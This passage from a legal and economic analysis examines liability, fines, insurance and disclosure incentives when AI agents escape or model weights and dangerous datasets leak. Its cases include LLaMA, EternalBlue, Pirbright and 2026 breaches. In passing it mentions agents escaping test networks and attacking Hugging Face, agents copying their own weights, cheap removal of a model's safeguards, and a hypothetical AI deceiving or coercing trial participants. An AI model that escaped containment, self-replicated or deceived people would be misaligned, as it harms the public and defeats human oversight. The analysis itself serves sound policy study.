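A statute for AI escapes would have to make similar choices. It could, for example, cover anyone who loses money because an agent made a computer service unavailable, and the reasonable cost of checking for intrusions. Companies that stopped work as a precaution would be a harder case. Excluding them would leave much of the loss uncompensated, but including them without a test of reasonableness would reward them for staying closed too long. The statute could cover only their losses during the time a competent security team would have needed to check their systems. None of the US bills discussed earlier is this specific.

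#### Fines equal to the unrecovered loss

A fine could restore the laboratory's incentive without anyone having to decide who deserves compensation. If a careless laboratory paid $300 million in damages and a $700 million fine, it would again face $20 million a year in expected costs and would take the measure. A regulator could also exclude losses from business that only moved to competitors and set the fine at $400 million, so that the laboratory paid $700 million in total, equal to society's real loss. That total would make the measure worthwhile under either negligence or strict liability.

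The regulator would not need to examine every victim's accounts to set a fine. Defra estimated the livestock industry's loss within months of the outbreak, although no court had awarded those farmers anything. An estimate good enough for a fine may therefore cost much less than thousands of individual claims.

Existing penalties are far below these amounts. The maximum penalty at Pirbright was £5,000, while the loss was £100 million. The California statute that requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Unlike a wider duty or a statutory claim, a fine compensates victims only if the government passes the money on.

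The regulator must also be willing to impose the fine. Spratt noted that Defra was both the regulator and the main customer for the Institute's work at Pirbright, which could look like a conflict of interest. A government that relies on a laboratory's AI models may be reluctant to fine the laboratory hundreds of millions of dollars.

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by ordering the precaution directly. After the first outbreak in 2007, the government refused to renew Merial's licence until the drains were improved. On 19 November, less than two weeks after production resumed, a faulty valve again released live virus into the drains, but Anderson reports that the improved drains contained it.

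## How containment and liability change when the escaped thing can be copied

The authorities ended the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright by slaughtering exposed animals. A laboratory that loses a file can't do the same, because it can't find and destroy every copy. Viruses and seeds also multiply, but under conditions that give people a chance to stop them.

### How a file differs from a virus or a seed

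Anyone with a computer can copy a file exactly and at almost no cost, and the thousandth copy works as well as the first. By contrast, a virus multiplies only in a living host and changes as it spreads, and a seed needs soil and a growing season. Viruses and seeds also eventually die in ordinary storage, while a file lasts as long as somebody keeps it. Importers could test modified rice or stop it at a port, but a file crosses a border in seconds.

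Anyone who has a file can also alter it, and even safeguards trained into a model are cheap to remove. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing them from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

Finally, a thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so the theft leaves at most a log entry, whereas a researcher may notice a sample missing from a freezer.

The main physical obstacle to copying a model's weights is their size. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill about two terabytes if each number takes two bytes, and sending them over a 100-megabit connection takes almost two days. One of the protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 therefore limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold its models' weights. Such a limit does not protect a file of expert answers about a pathogen, which may fit in an email.

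### What Meta could do about LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents, and someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

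Meta asked websites to remove copies of the weights. According to Vice, one request described a user's repository as an unauthorised distribution that infringed copyright or was otherwise improper, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned people not to upload the weights. After Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub applied the takedown to a network of 403 connected repositories. Cooperative websites could remove many copies, but the torrents and private copies remained.

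The legal basis for such requests is uncertain. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so model weights may not qualify because an automated process sets them. Trade secret law is a better fit for weights, but they soon lose that protection once anyone can download them. A laboratory would have a stronger copyright claim over a dataset that its staff wrote.

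A product recall is also a poor analogy for recovering a leaked AI model. Recalls work because the manufacturer can often reach the owners, who usually want the fault repaired, whereas people who download a leaked model want to keep it.

By mid-March programmers had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. There are no publicly known lawsuits over harm done with a leaked copy. That may be because the copies did little harm, or because no victim could connect a particular fraud to them.

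### The American exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The leak of EternalBlue did much more obvious damage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, for spying. A still-unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. North Korea used it in May in WannaCry, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment, and Russia used it in June in NotPetya, which destroyed data. Fortune (2019) puts the damage from such attacks at billions of dollars.

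#### Who paid

The victims of the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks and their insurers bore most of the losses. WannaCry cost England's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. The drug company Merck put its NotPetya losses at about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers then settled.

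The NotPetya malware hit two American hospital operators on the same day, and both sued Nuance, a supplier of dictation software, alleging that the malware had reached them through its network. Princeton Community Hospital claimed about $6.8 million beyond what its insurers had paid. In *Princeton Community Hospital Association, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2020), a federal court in West Virginia let the case continue, partly because destroyed computers might count as tangible property damage. Heritage Valley had bought its software under a 2003 contract with a company that Nuance later acquired. In *Heritage Valley Health System, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (Colville, 2020), a federal judge in Pennsylvania permanently dismissed its claim.

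#### Why the NSA did not pay

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives consent for many negligence claims involving injury or property damage. A lawyer quoted by BenefitsPRO (2017) thought the Act was probably the best option for WannaCry's victims, but he expected negligence to be hard to prove because nearly every relevant document would be classified.

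The Act also excludes claims over officials' policy judgments, known as discretionary functions, which almost certainly include the decision to keep a software flaw secret for spying. Claimants do better if they can show that an employee broke a specific rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Can Mass Shooting Victims Sue the United States?* discusses *Sanders v. United States* (2019), in which an appeals court let victims of a church shooting sue over the background check that failed to stop the gunman from buying his weapon. The examiner had allegedly skipped mandatory steps, and the government settled in 2021 for $88 million. Breaking a mandatory rule about storing exploits might support a similar claim, but victims would first have to find out about the rule.

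British hospitals could not have claimed under the Act, because it excludes injuries suffered abroad. This is a serious gap when an artefact can do damage in dozens of countries within a day.

Causation would have been hard to prove too. NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords, and Heritage Valley's own evidence traced it through hijacked user accounts. Fortune describes a similar dispute over a later ransomware attack on Baltimore, in which a former NSA hacker argued that the malware did not need EternalBlue.

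The states that launched the attacks were no easier to sue. Martin (2021) explains in *Hacks Dangerous to Human Life* that Americans have tried and failed to sue foreign governments over cyberattacks under the usual exceptions to state immunity.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* argues that a spy agency has to use undisclosed flaws and that there is no evidence the NSA was hoarding ones it didn't need. Microsoft's president had compared the loss of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, and the article replies that such a theft would be no reason to give up missiles. This is a reasonable defence of having the exploit, but it doesn't excuse losing it. The comparison also understates the harm, since a stolen missile can be fired only once, while a stolen exploit can be copied and used repeatedly.

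A private laboratory does not have the NSA's immunity. If it loses a similar exploit, foreign victims can at least try to sue it in its home courts. But if a government agency loses its copy of the laboratory's exploit, the victims face all the defences available to the NSA.

### Stolen access, stolen copies and running agents

The incidents of 2026 show why it matters whether a copy got out. In April a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to Claude Mythos and shared that access with colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group guessed where the model was online from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company. The group asked only for harmless things, such as simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice and cut it off. The weights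 had stayed on machines where Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

Mercor's breach has led to several class actions against the company over personal information, but apparently to no lawsuits over the details that helped strangers find Mythos.

Intruders copied material from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. According to the Chinese-language report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks noticed misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and told customers that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. In November it said that intruders had accessed some datasets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the second of two attacks exposed tens of thousands of files.

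The known losses spread to Fireworks' customers and beyond. The Russian business site Инк reports that Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, and that an attacker used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) says the software company Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks the morning after the first warning. The deletion was sensible, but it did not remove the copies the attackers already had.

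The owner of stolen credentials can change them, which makes every copy useless, but nobody can do this to stolen model weights or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

An escaped agent is easier to stop if its weights stay in the laboratory. OpenAI was still running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could switch off their machines, and it had records of what they did.

| What is outside | Can the laboratory stop it? | What may remain |
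|---|---|---|
| Access to a model it hosts | Yes, by closing the accounts | Anything the users produced |
| An agent running on its machines | Yes, once it notices | Malicious code, stolen data |
| A copied password | Yes, by changing it | Whatever the thief did first |
| Copied weights or a dataset | No | Every copy, and altered versions |

A court should judge a laboratory's conduct after an agent escapes partly by how quickly it stopped the agent. When weights leak, almost all the useful care has to come before the leak. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine would pose both problems. Kahn relays a warning from Anthropic that small models might soon be able to replicate themselves. Small models are the more plausible risk for now, since the largest ones need a lot of specialised hardware to run.

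### Late discovery and altered copies

A leak can cause harm years after the carelessness that led to it, when it may be too late to sue. In California, the owner of damaged property normally has three years to sue. That period can start when the owner suspects wrongdoing, even if they don't know who was responsible. The state's Supreme Court took this view in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a claim over a drug whose manufacturer the claimant could not identify.

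Suppose a hacker wrecks a factory's machines in 2027, and the owner learns in 2031 that the hacker used a model stolen from a laboratory. The laboratory would argue that the time limit for suing began in 2027, because the owner suspected a crime from the start. The owner could rely on *Fox v. Ethicon* (2005), in which the California Supreme Court gave a patient more time to sue the maker of a surgical stapler because she at first had reason to suspect only her surgeon. The laboratory's careless storage is likewise a separate wrong from the hacker's attack.

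In England, negligence claims that don't involve personal injury generally expire 15 years after the careless act, even if nobody has yet suffered any harm, unless the defendant deliberately concealed the facts. A leaked file can easily remain available for longer than that.

Altered copies complicate causation. If one stranger removes a leaked model's refusals, another trains it on malicious code and a third uses it against a factory, the laboratory will argue that the model used in the attack was no longer the one it lost. That argument should not help much if the change was cheap and obvious, like removing refusals. It is stronger if the second stranger spent millions of dollars giving the model a new ability. As in a theft case, a jury may also assign part of the blame to strangers whom the factory will never find.

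### Which artefacts a laboratory has reason to guard

Suppose storing a file carries a 2% yearly chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of harm, and an $8 million measure would cut that chance to 0.5%. If the file is a set of commercial weights whose loss would cost the laboratory $600 million in sales, the measure saves the laboratory an expected $9 million a year, so it would take the measure even if nobody could sue.

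A dataset about pathogens or a model trained to misbehave may have no sale value, and the laboratory still has the original after a leak. The laboratory then loses almost nothing, apart from embarrassment if the public finds out, so damages have to provide nearly all of its incentive to prevent leaks.

Commercial value doesn't guarantee good security either. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, as saying that better protection would require isolated systems and tighter limits on staff access. These measures could slow model development. In August Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, but said no leading developer had reached the necessary level. After a theft, a claimant could use that admission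 to show that the danger was foreseeable, while Anthropic could use its comparison with other developers to show that it had followed industry practice.

### Tracing and the reward for silence

Victims can claim damages only if they know whose file caused the harm. Suppose they have a 35% chance of tracing a leak of the dangerous dataset to the laboratory. Without the measure, the laboratory's expected damages are 35% of 2% of $1 billion, or $7 million a year. This is less than the measure's $8 million cost, so the laboratory won't buy it, even though the measure would prevent $15 million a year in expected harm.

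A 35% chance may be too high. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI's security team noticed the activity from its own side and OpenAI came forward. After a leak, the misuse happens on a stranger's computer, so a laboratory that knows about the leak may not know about the attack, and the victim won't know there was a leak.

Liability can discourage a laboratory from disclosing a leak. Suppose a laboratory discovers that it has carelessly leaked a file that will cause $1 billion of harm if nobody hears about it, or $400 million if the laboratory warns people promptly. Warning people identifies the laboratory, which then pays the $400 million. If it says nothing, it has a 35% chance of paying $1 billion, which is an expected cost of $350 million. The laboratory therefore expects to save $50 million by staying silent, even though its silence causes an additional $600 million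 of harm to other people.

Under negligence law, a laboratory that has taken reasonable care can report the leak and still win in court. Under strict liability it would have to pay anyway, so it would have a reason to keep quiet. This weakens the case for strict liability where detection depends on the laboratory's own report, though a careful laboratory may also keep quiet under negligence law if it doesn't trust a jury to recognise its care.

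### Publishing instead of leaking

Strict liability that covered only leaks would give laboratories an incentive to publish, and so would negligence liability if courts awarded damages for careless storage but not for deliberate release. A laboratory with a dangerous file of little commercial value could then save the $8 million by releasing the file, which would raise the chance that outsiders get it from 2% to 100%.

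Ramakrishnan identifies a similar problem in the rules on causation. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can keep logs of use that may help a victim prove the model contributed to an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, the victim has much less evidence. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this because a jury may find the release itself unreasonable. Strict liability would not, because the developer's reasons for releasing the model would not matter.

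That protection is weaker for datasets, because American courts are reluctant to hold publishers liable for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim against its publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let a claim over a manual for contract killers proceed, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. A laboratory that published a dangerous dataset for research would more closely resemble the mushroom guide's publisher. A laboratory that left the dataset on an unprotected server would have difficulty arguing that doing so was speech.

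The best way to remove this incentive is to judge both decisions by the same standard, weighing the danger each created against its benefit to other people. Careful publication would often pass that test, but a leak seldom would, because the laboratory didn't choose what to disclose or warn anybody first.

#### When something equivalent is already public

A leak causes little additional harm if anyone can already download something just as dangerous. Suppose criminals with a particular model would do $10 million of damage a month. If a laboratory leaks it 18 months before an equivalent becomes public, the leak adds $180 million of harm, compared with $10 million if the leak happens one month before. The criminals may go on using the leaked copy for years, but once the equivalent is public, they would do the same damage without it.

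LLaMA's leak gave unauthorised users a head start of roughly four and a half months, the time between the leak and the release of Llama 2. The estimate would be higher if the leak influenced Meta's decision to publish Llama 2, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

A laboratory should not be able to escape liability too easily by arguing that an equivalent model was already public. The public model has to be equivalent for the use that caused the harm, and a model with similar mathematics scores may be much worse at writing exploits. The public version may also have safeguards that the leaked one lacks. If two laboratories carelessly leak equivalent models, a court should not let each escape liability by pointing to the other's leak.

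Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers may be able to stop direct attempts, but that rivals who buy other people's conversations with a model are harder to catch. A laboratory sued over stolen weights might therefore argue that the abilities would soon have spread anyway. It would need evidence of when they would have spread, because even a few months could matter a great deal to the victims.

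### Remedies that might work for copies

#### Marking

A laboratory can make small changes to each recipient's copy of a model so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. When a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked a watermarked copy. For datasets, researchers add unique random sequences, called canary strings, to the files. If a model can complete a file's sequence, its developer probably trained it on that file.

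Putting a distinct mark in each copy of a model is cheap and could settle disputes between a laboratory and its testers over whose copy leaked. But someone who retrains the model may damage the mark, and two recipients who compare their copies may find it. A mark doesn't help a victim who never sees the attacker's copy. If only the laboratory can read the mark, it can still keep quiet, so it would be better to give a regulator the means of reading it.

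#### Liability by share of risk

Courts have occasionally divided the loss when nobody can say whose product did the harm. Ramakrishnan cites *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which California's Supreme Court let daughters recover for harm from a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier, with each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos pay according to the risk each had created, though Parliament soon reversed this for the cancer concerned.

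Suppose three laboratories hold equivalent files, and their chances of a leak are 3%, 1% and 1%. If liability for an untraced copy were split in proportion to those chances, they would pay 60%, 20% and 20% of the loss. The first laboratory could reduce its share to a third by cutting its chance of a leak to 1%, so it would have a reason to improve its security.

However, sales figures are much easier to establish than the probability of a leak. The drug companies had also all sold the drug, while two of the three laboratories may have leaked nothing. A fair rule would cover only careless laboratories and let each one avoid liability by proving that its copy never got out. That would reward good records, but it is difficult to prove that nobody copied a file. This remedy seems workable only when a few known organisations held the same artefact, such as a laboratory and its outside testers.

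#### Penalties for concealment

In the earlier example, if the authorities have the same 35% chance of discovering concealment, the penalty for it would have to exceed about $143 million to make silence more expensive than a warning. Courts could also raise damages to make up for untraced leaks, but raising them for laboratories that had reported themselves would make silence even more attractive.

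California's penalties for the largest developers also cover failure to report certain incidents, but they are far too small for a theft of model weights. The statute requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury, when a warning is already late. The EU's code of practice goes further and asks developers to report serious security breaches, including the loss of weights, usually within five days. Those reports go to regulators, who would have to pass the information on before it could help a victim.

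The law on time limits also provides a useful penalty for concealment. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that defendants who intentionally hide their identity may be unable to argue that a claim was filed too late. A laboratory that conceals a leak would face claims for longer, but only from victims who eventually identify the laboratory.

#### Duties to warn

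Uber's drivers heard about the Fireworks breach at least partly because data-breach laws protect personal information. No equally general law requires a laboratory to warn the public when it loses an exploit or a file about pathogens. Negligence law may fill part of the gap, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the conduct was blameless.

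The warning should usually go first to people who can fix the weakness, because a public announcement also shows criminals what to look for. Fortune (2017) reports that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch a month before the exploit became public, which must have prevented much damage. WannaCry still spread two months after the patch, through computers whose owners had not installed it.

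A warning is less useful after the leak of a general model, since no single repair protects against everything the model can do. The laboratory could still tell software companies which flaws the model had found in testing, and let them use its own copy to look for others before the thieves do.

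## Losses larger than a laboratory can pay

A court can order a laboratory to pay for everything that strangers do with a leaked file, but it can't collect more than the laboratory owns. Victims aren't compensated for losses beyond that amount, and the prospect of owing the excess doesn't make the laboratory more careful. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and who treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000.

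Suppose a laboratory's work carries a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident that causes $100 billion in losses. A safety measure that costs $200 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing expected losses from $500 million a year to $200 million. That $300 million reduction is more than the measure costs. But if the laboratory has only $20 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that in damages. Under a negligence rule, its expected liability without the measure is therefore 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. This is less than the $200 million the measure costs, so the laboratory saves money by leaving it out.

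Under negligence, the laboratory would choose the measure only if it had at least $40 billion in assets. Under strict liability it would need about $67 billion, because the measure would then save it only 0.3% of its assets each year. Shavell proves formally that the problem is generally milder under negligence, as it is with other gaps in damages. Insolvency also affects activity levels. A power company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it considers only the $100 million it could lose.

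The relevant assets are everything the owners could lose, including the future profits reflected in the share price. Investors value the largest AI companies at far more than $67 billion, so those companies might well pay for the measure, but they would still undercount a trillion-dollar loss. Their value might also collapse after a disaster, leaving less for the victims. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on the company's chips or data centres would be paid first.

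### Poor laboratories and their richer partners

The problem is much worse for small organisations. A contractor with $30 million that tests the same model faces at most $150,000 a year in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to buy any measure that costs more. A university research group may own almost nothing. Its university may have a large endowment to lose, but the researchers who decide how to store a dangerous dataset don't bear that loss.

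A rich company can also limit its losses by moving its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with, say, $10 million. If the subsidiary causes more harm than it can pay for, the parent normally loses only what it invested. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough by itself to make the owner pay.

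One remedy is to make a richer party liable too. Shavell thinks this reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A laboratory that hires a tester meets both conditions. It chooses the tester, decides what to send and can insist on monitoring. American courts already make companies pay for some harm done by contractors they hire for inherently dangerous work. The remedy is less useful against a cloud provider or an investor who doesn't know what the tester is running, because liability would raise costs without making anyone more careful.

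A government could instead require everyone who handles dangerous artefacts to hold a minimum level of assets. This would exclude people who can cover their expected losses but not the worst accident. Suppose a university group's study has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $100,000, which a grant could cover, but no research group holds $1 billion.

### Multiplying damages

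Some laboratories avoid paying because nobody connects them with the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have often treated this as the same problem as insolvency, and propose separating the two. The distinction is useful because the standard remedy for untraced harm does not address insolvency.

That remedy is to divide damages by the probability that the defendant has to pay. In the earlier example, victims had a 35% chance of tracing a leaked dataset that did $1 billion of harm, so if they succeed, the award is $1 billion divided by 0.35, or about $2.86 billion. This raises the laboratory's expected damages from $7 million a year to $20 million, so it buys the $8 million containment measure.

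Courts occasionally reason this way. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two guests bitten by bedbugs in a Chicago motel, although each had received only $5,000 in compensation. Judge Posner explained that someone who gets caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught.

The multiplier depends on the chance of getting caught, which is hard to estimate because there is no record of untraced leaks. For a leak that causes $1 billion in harm, a jury that guesses 10% instead of 35% would award $10 billion instead of $2.86 billion. The multiplier should not apply to a laboratory that reports its own leak. A laboratory also can't pay the larger award if it can't pay $1 billion.

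### Charging for near misses

Weil would address insolvency by charging for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

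The same method can correct the shortfall in the $100 billion example. The laboratory could pay only $20 billion after a catastrophe, leaving $80 billion unpaid, or an expected $400 million a year. Suppose its agents also make a small escape through the same weakness about once every ten years. A punitive award of $4 billion after each small escape, which the laboratory could pay, would cost it an average of $400 million a year. If the $200 million measure cut small escapes and catastrophes by 60% each, it would save the laboratory $240 million in punitive damages and $60 million in ordinary damages, so the laboratory would take the measure even under strict liability.

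Weil accepts that this fails if smaller accidents seldom precede catastrophes. The 2026 escapes suggest that smaller accidents do come first with agents, but a spy could copy model weights without causing one beforehand. He also recognises that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. This could be a serious weakness for containment, because a laboratory that faces a $4 billion bill for a minor escape has a strong reason to prevent or conceal minor escapes, whether or not doing so makes a major one less likely.

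#### Fault and the Constitution

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks claimants probably could not prove in most AI cases. A laboratory that restarted a test after a known breakout might count as reckless, but misconfiguring a network by honest mistake would not. State courts or legislators could relax the requirement to prove malice or recklessness.

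State law can't override the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to one. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone hurt by a catastrophe.

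The most helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But it explained in 2007 that it had meant only potential harm to the claimant. A fine might therefore be legally safer than a private award, because the state can penalise a risk to the public, subject to a separate constitutional limit on excessive fines. A fine would also avoid awarding a trial participant $20 million for a disaster that didn't happen.

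Either version depends on an estimate of a catastrophe that never occurred. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argues that juries only have to avoid consistent bias, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. He adds elsewhere that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, but experts disagree so widely about these probabilities that a company may be unable to calculate what it should expect to pay. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, still considered existing law inadequate in October.

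### Insurance

Insurance converts an unlikely loss into a yearly premium. If the law required the laboratory in the example to insure the whole $100 billion, and the insurer could observe its containment, a fair premium would be $500 million without the measure and $200 million with it. The laboratory would spend $200 million on the measure to save $300 million in premiums. Without this requirement, it has little reason to buy such a policy, because four fifths of the premium would cover losses beyond its own $20 billion.

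The benefit of insurance depends on which safety measures the insurer can observe. If it charges the same premium with or without a measure, a fully insured laboratory has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one with $20 billion at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance weakens care in that situation. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason. An insurer can easily check for a safety device but has more trouble checking how people behave. It could confirm that a laboratory's test network has no internet connection, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the person on night duty reads the alerts.

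Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a company has no reason to insure against harm that nobody can make it pay for. If a state's courts refuse claims for pure economic loss, a policy covering those claims would cost almost nothing and would give no one a financial reason to prevent the loss.

#### What insurers were selling in late 2026

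The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That is one two-thousandth of the loss in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. Weil, speaking to AXRP, estimated that any current policy covers at most around $10 billion.

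In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company had also given uncapped indemnities, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

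Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't mean the insurer has done so. The broadest standard form removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains. Verisk, which publishes the form, is considering another exclusion for AI agents.

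Policies written for AI may not fit containment failures either. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems whose workings the buyer can't explain. A laboratory would have trouble insuring an unreleased model on either set of terms, especially if it had switched off the model's safeguards to see what it would do. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, adds that the laboratory's own cyber policy won't automatically cover attacks on other people. The laboratory's cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act, so showing that an agent went rogue may not be enough to support a claim.

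The victim is in a better position because, according to Stewarts, typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program, and few yet exclude AI. After paying a victim, an insurer can usually sue whoever caused the loss in the victim's place. This could matter a great deal for containment, because an insurer may have many similar claims to combine and has less need than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with AI companies. But the insurer can recover only what the victim could have recovered.

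Insurers have few past accidents to base prices on, and a new model can make last year's record useless. They partly compensate by simulating how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit. Simulation is easier for a customer-service chatbot than for an agent that might look for a hole in its test network. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to build an insurance market.

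Another use of insurance, suggested by David Sacks, is to deny executives personal liability cover in some cases where staff had reported a safety problem internally. Executives would certainly pay attention to such reports, but some might also prefer that staff not write them.

### Pools, caps and public money

Some people in the insurance industry want the American government to cover the largest AI losses. The usual precedent is nuclear power. Many countries make a plant's operator strictly liable, even if another company made the faulty part, and require it to carry insurance. In the United States, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Total liability is capped at roughly $16 billion, and Congress would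 decide what to do about the rest.

An AI version of the American nuclear liability pool would place liability on the laboratory that developed the model, require it to buy whatever insurance exists, and make other laboratories contribute after a large accident. A victim would no longer have to work out whether the laboratory, its tester or its cloud host made the mistake. The laboratories would also have a reason to check one another's containment, although as competitors they may not want to show one another their security arrangements. The American pool spreads contributions across more than 90 reactors, whereas six laboratories would each have to promise more than $2.5 billion to match it.

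Weil opposes the cap because it lets developers ignore the worst outcomes and shifts that part of the risk to the public, though it suits a system whose main purpose is compensation. A cap of $20 billion would give even the richest laboratory the same incentive as the one in the example, which refuses to spend $200 million to prevent a $100 billion loss. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can insist on it, whereas nobody knows how to make AI systems of any capability safe.

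The case for capping liability is that the public will probably pay anyway. Japan had no cap when Tepco's Fukushima plant failed in 2011. The law required Tepco to hold 120 billion yen in cover, but compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, and the state had to provide the money. The state also took control of Tepco, so the company's shareholders lost far more than the required cover. A cap at that level would have spared them most of this loss without saving the public anything.

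A fund could also pay small claims without a finding of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) includes such schemes among three ways to address harm from AI agents, because they pay victims quickly. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines this way, using a tax on each dose. A similar fund would help the forty organisations in the earlier example, each of which lost $20,000 and had no good reason to sue. But if every laboratory paid the same levy, the fund would do nothing to improve containment. It would have to set each laboratory's levy according to its precautions, or have the right to recover its payments from careless laboratories.

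### Putting a price on dangerous research

Virus research shows the same problem more clearly, because an accident in a small university laboratory could start a pandemic. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, researchers at Oxford, proposed that laboratories which make viruses more dangerous in order to study them should insure against the risk or pay for it. The cost of the research would then include the price of the accident risk. Funders would have to decide whether an experiment was worth its full cost, and a safer experiment that answered the same question would be cheaper.

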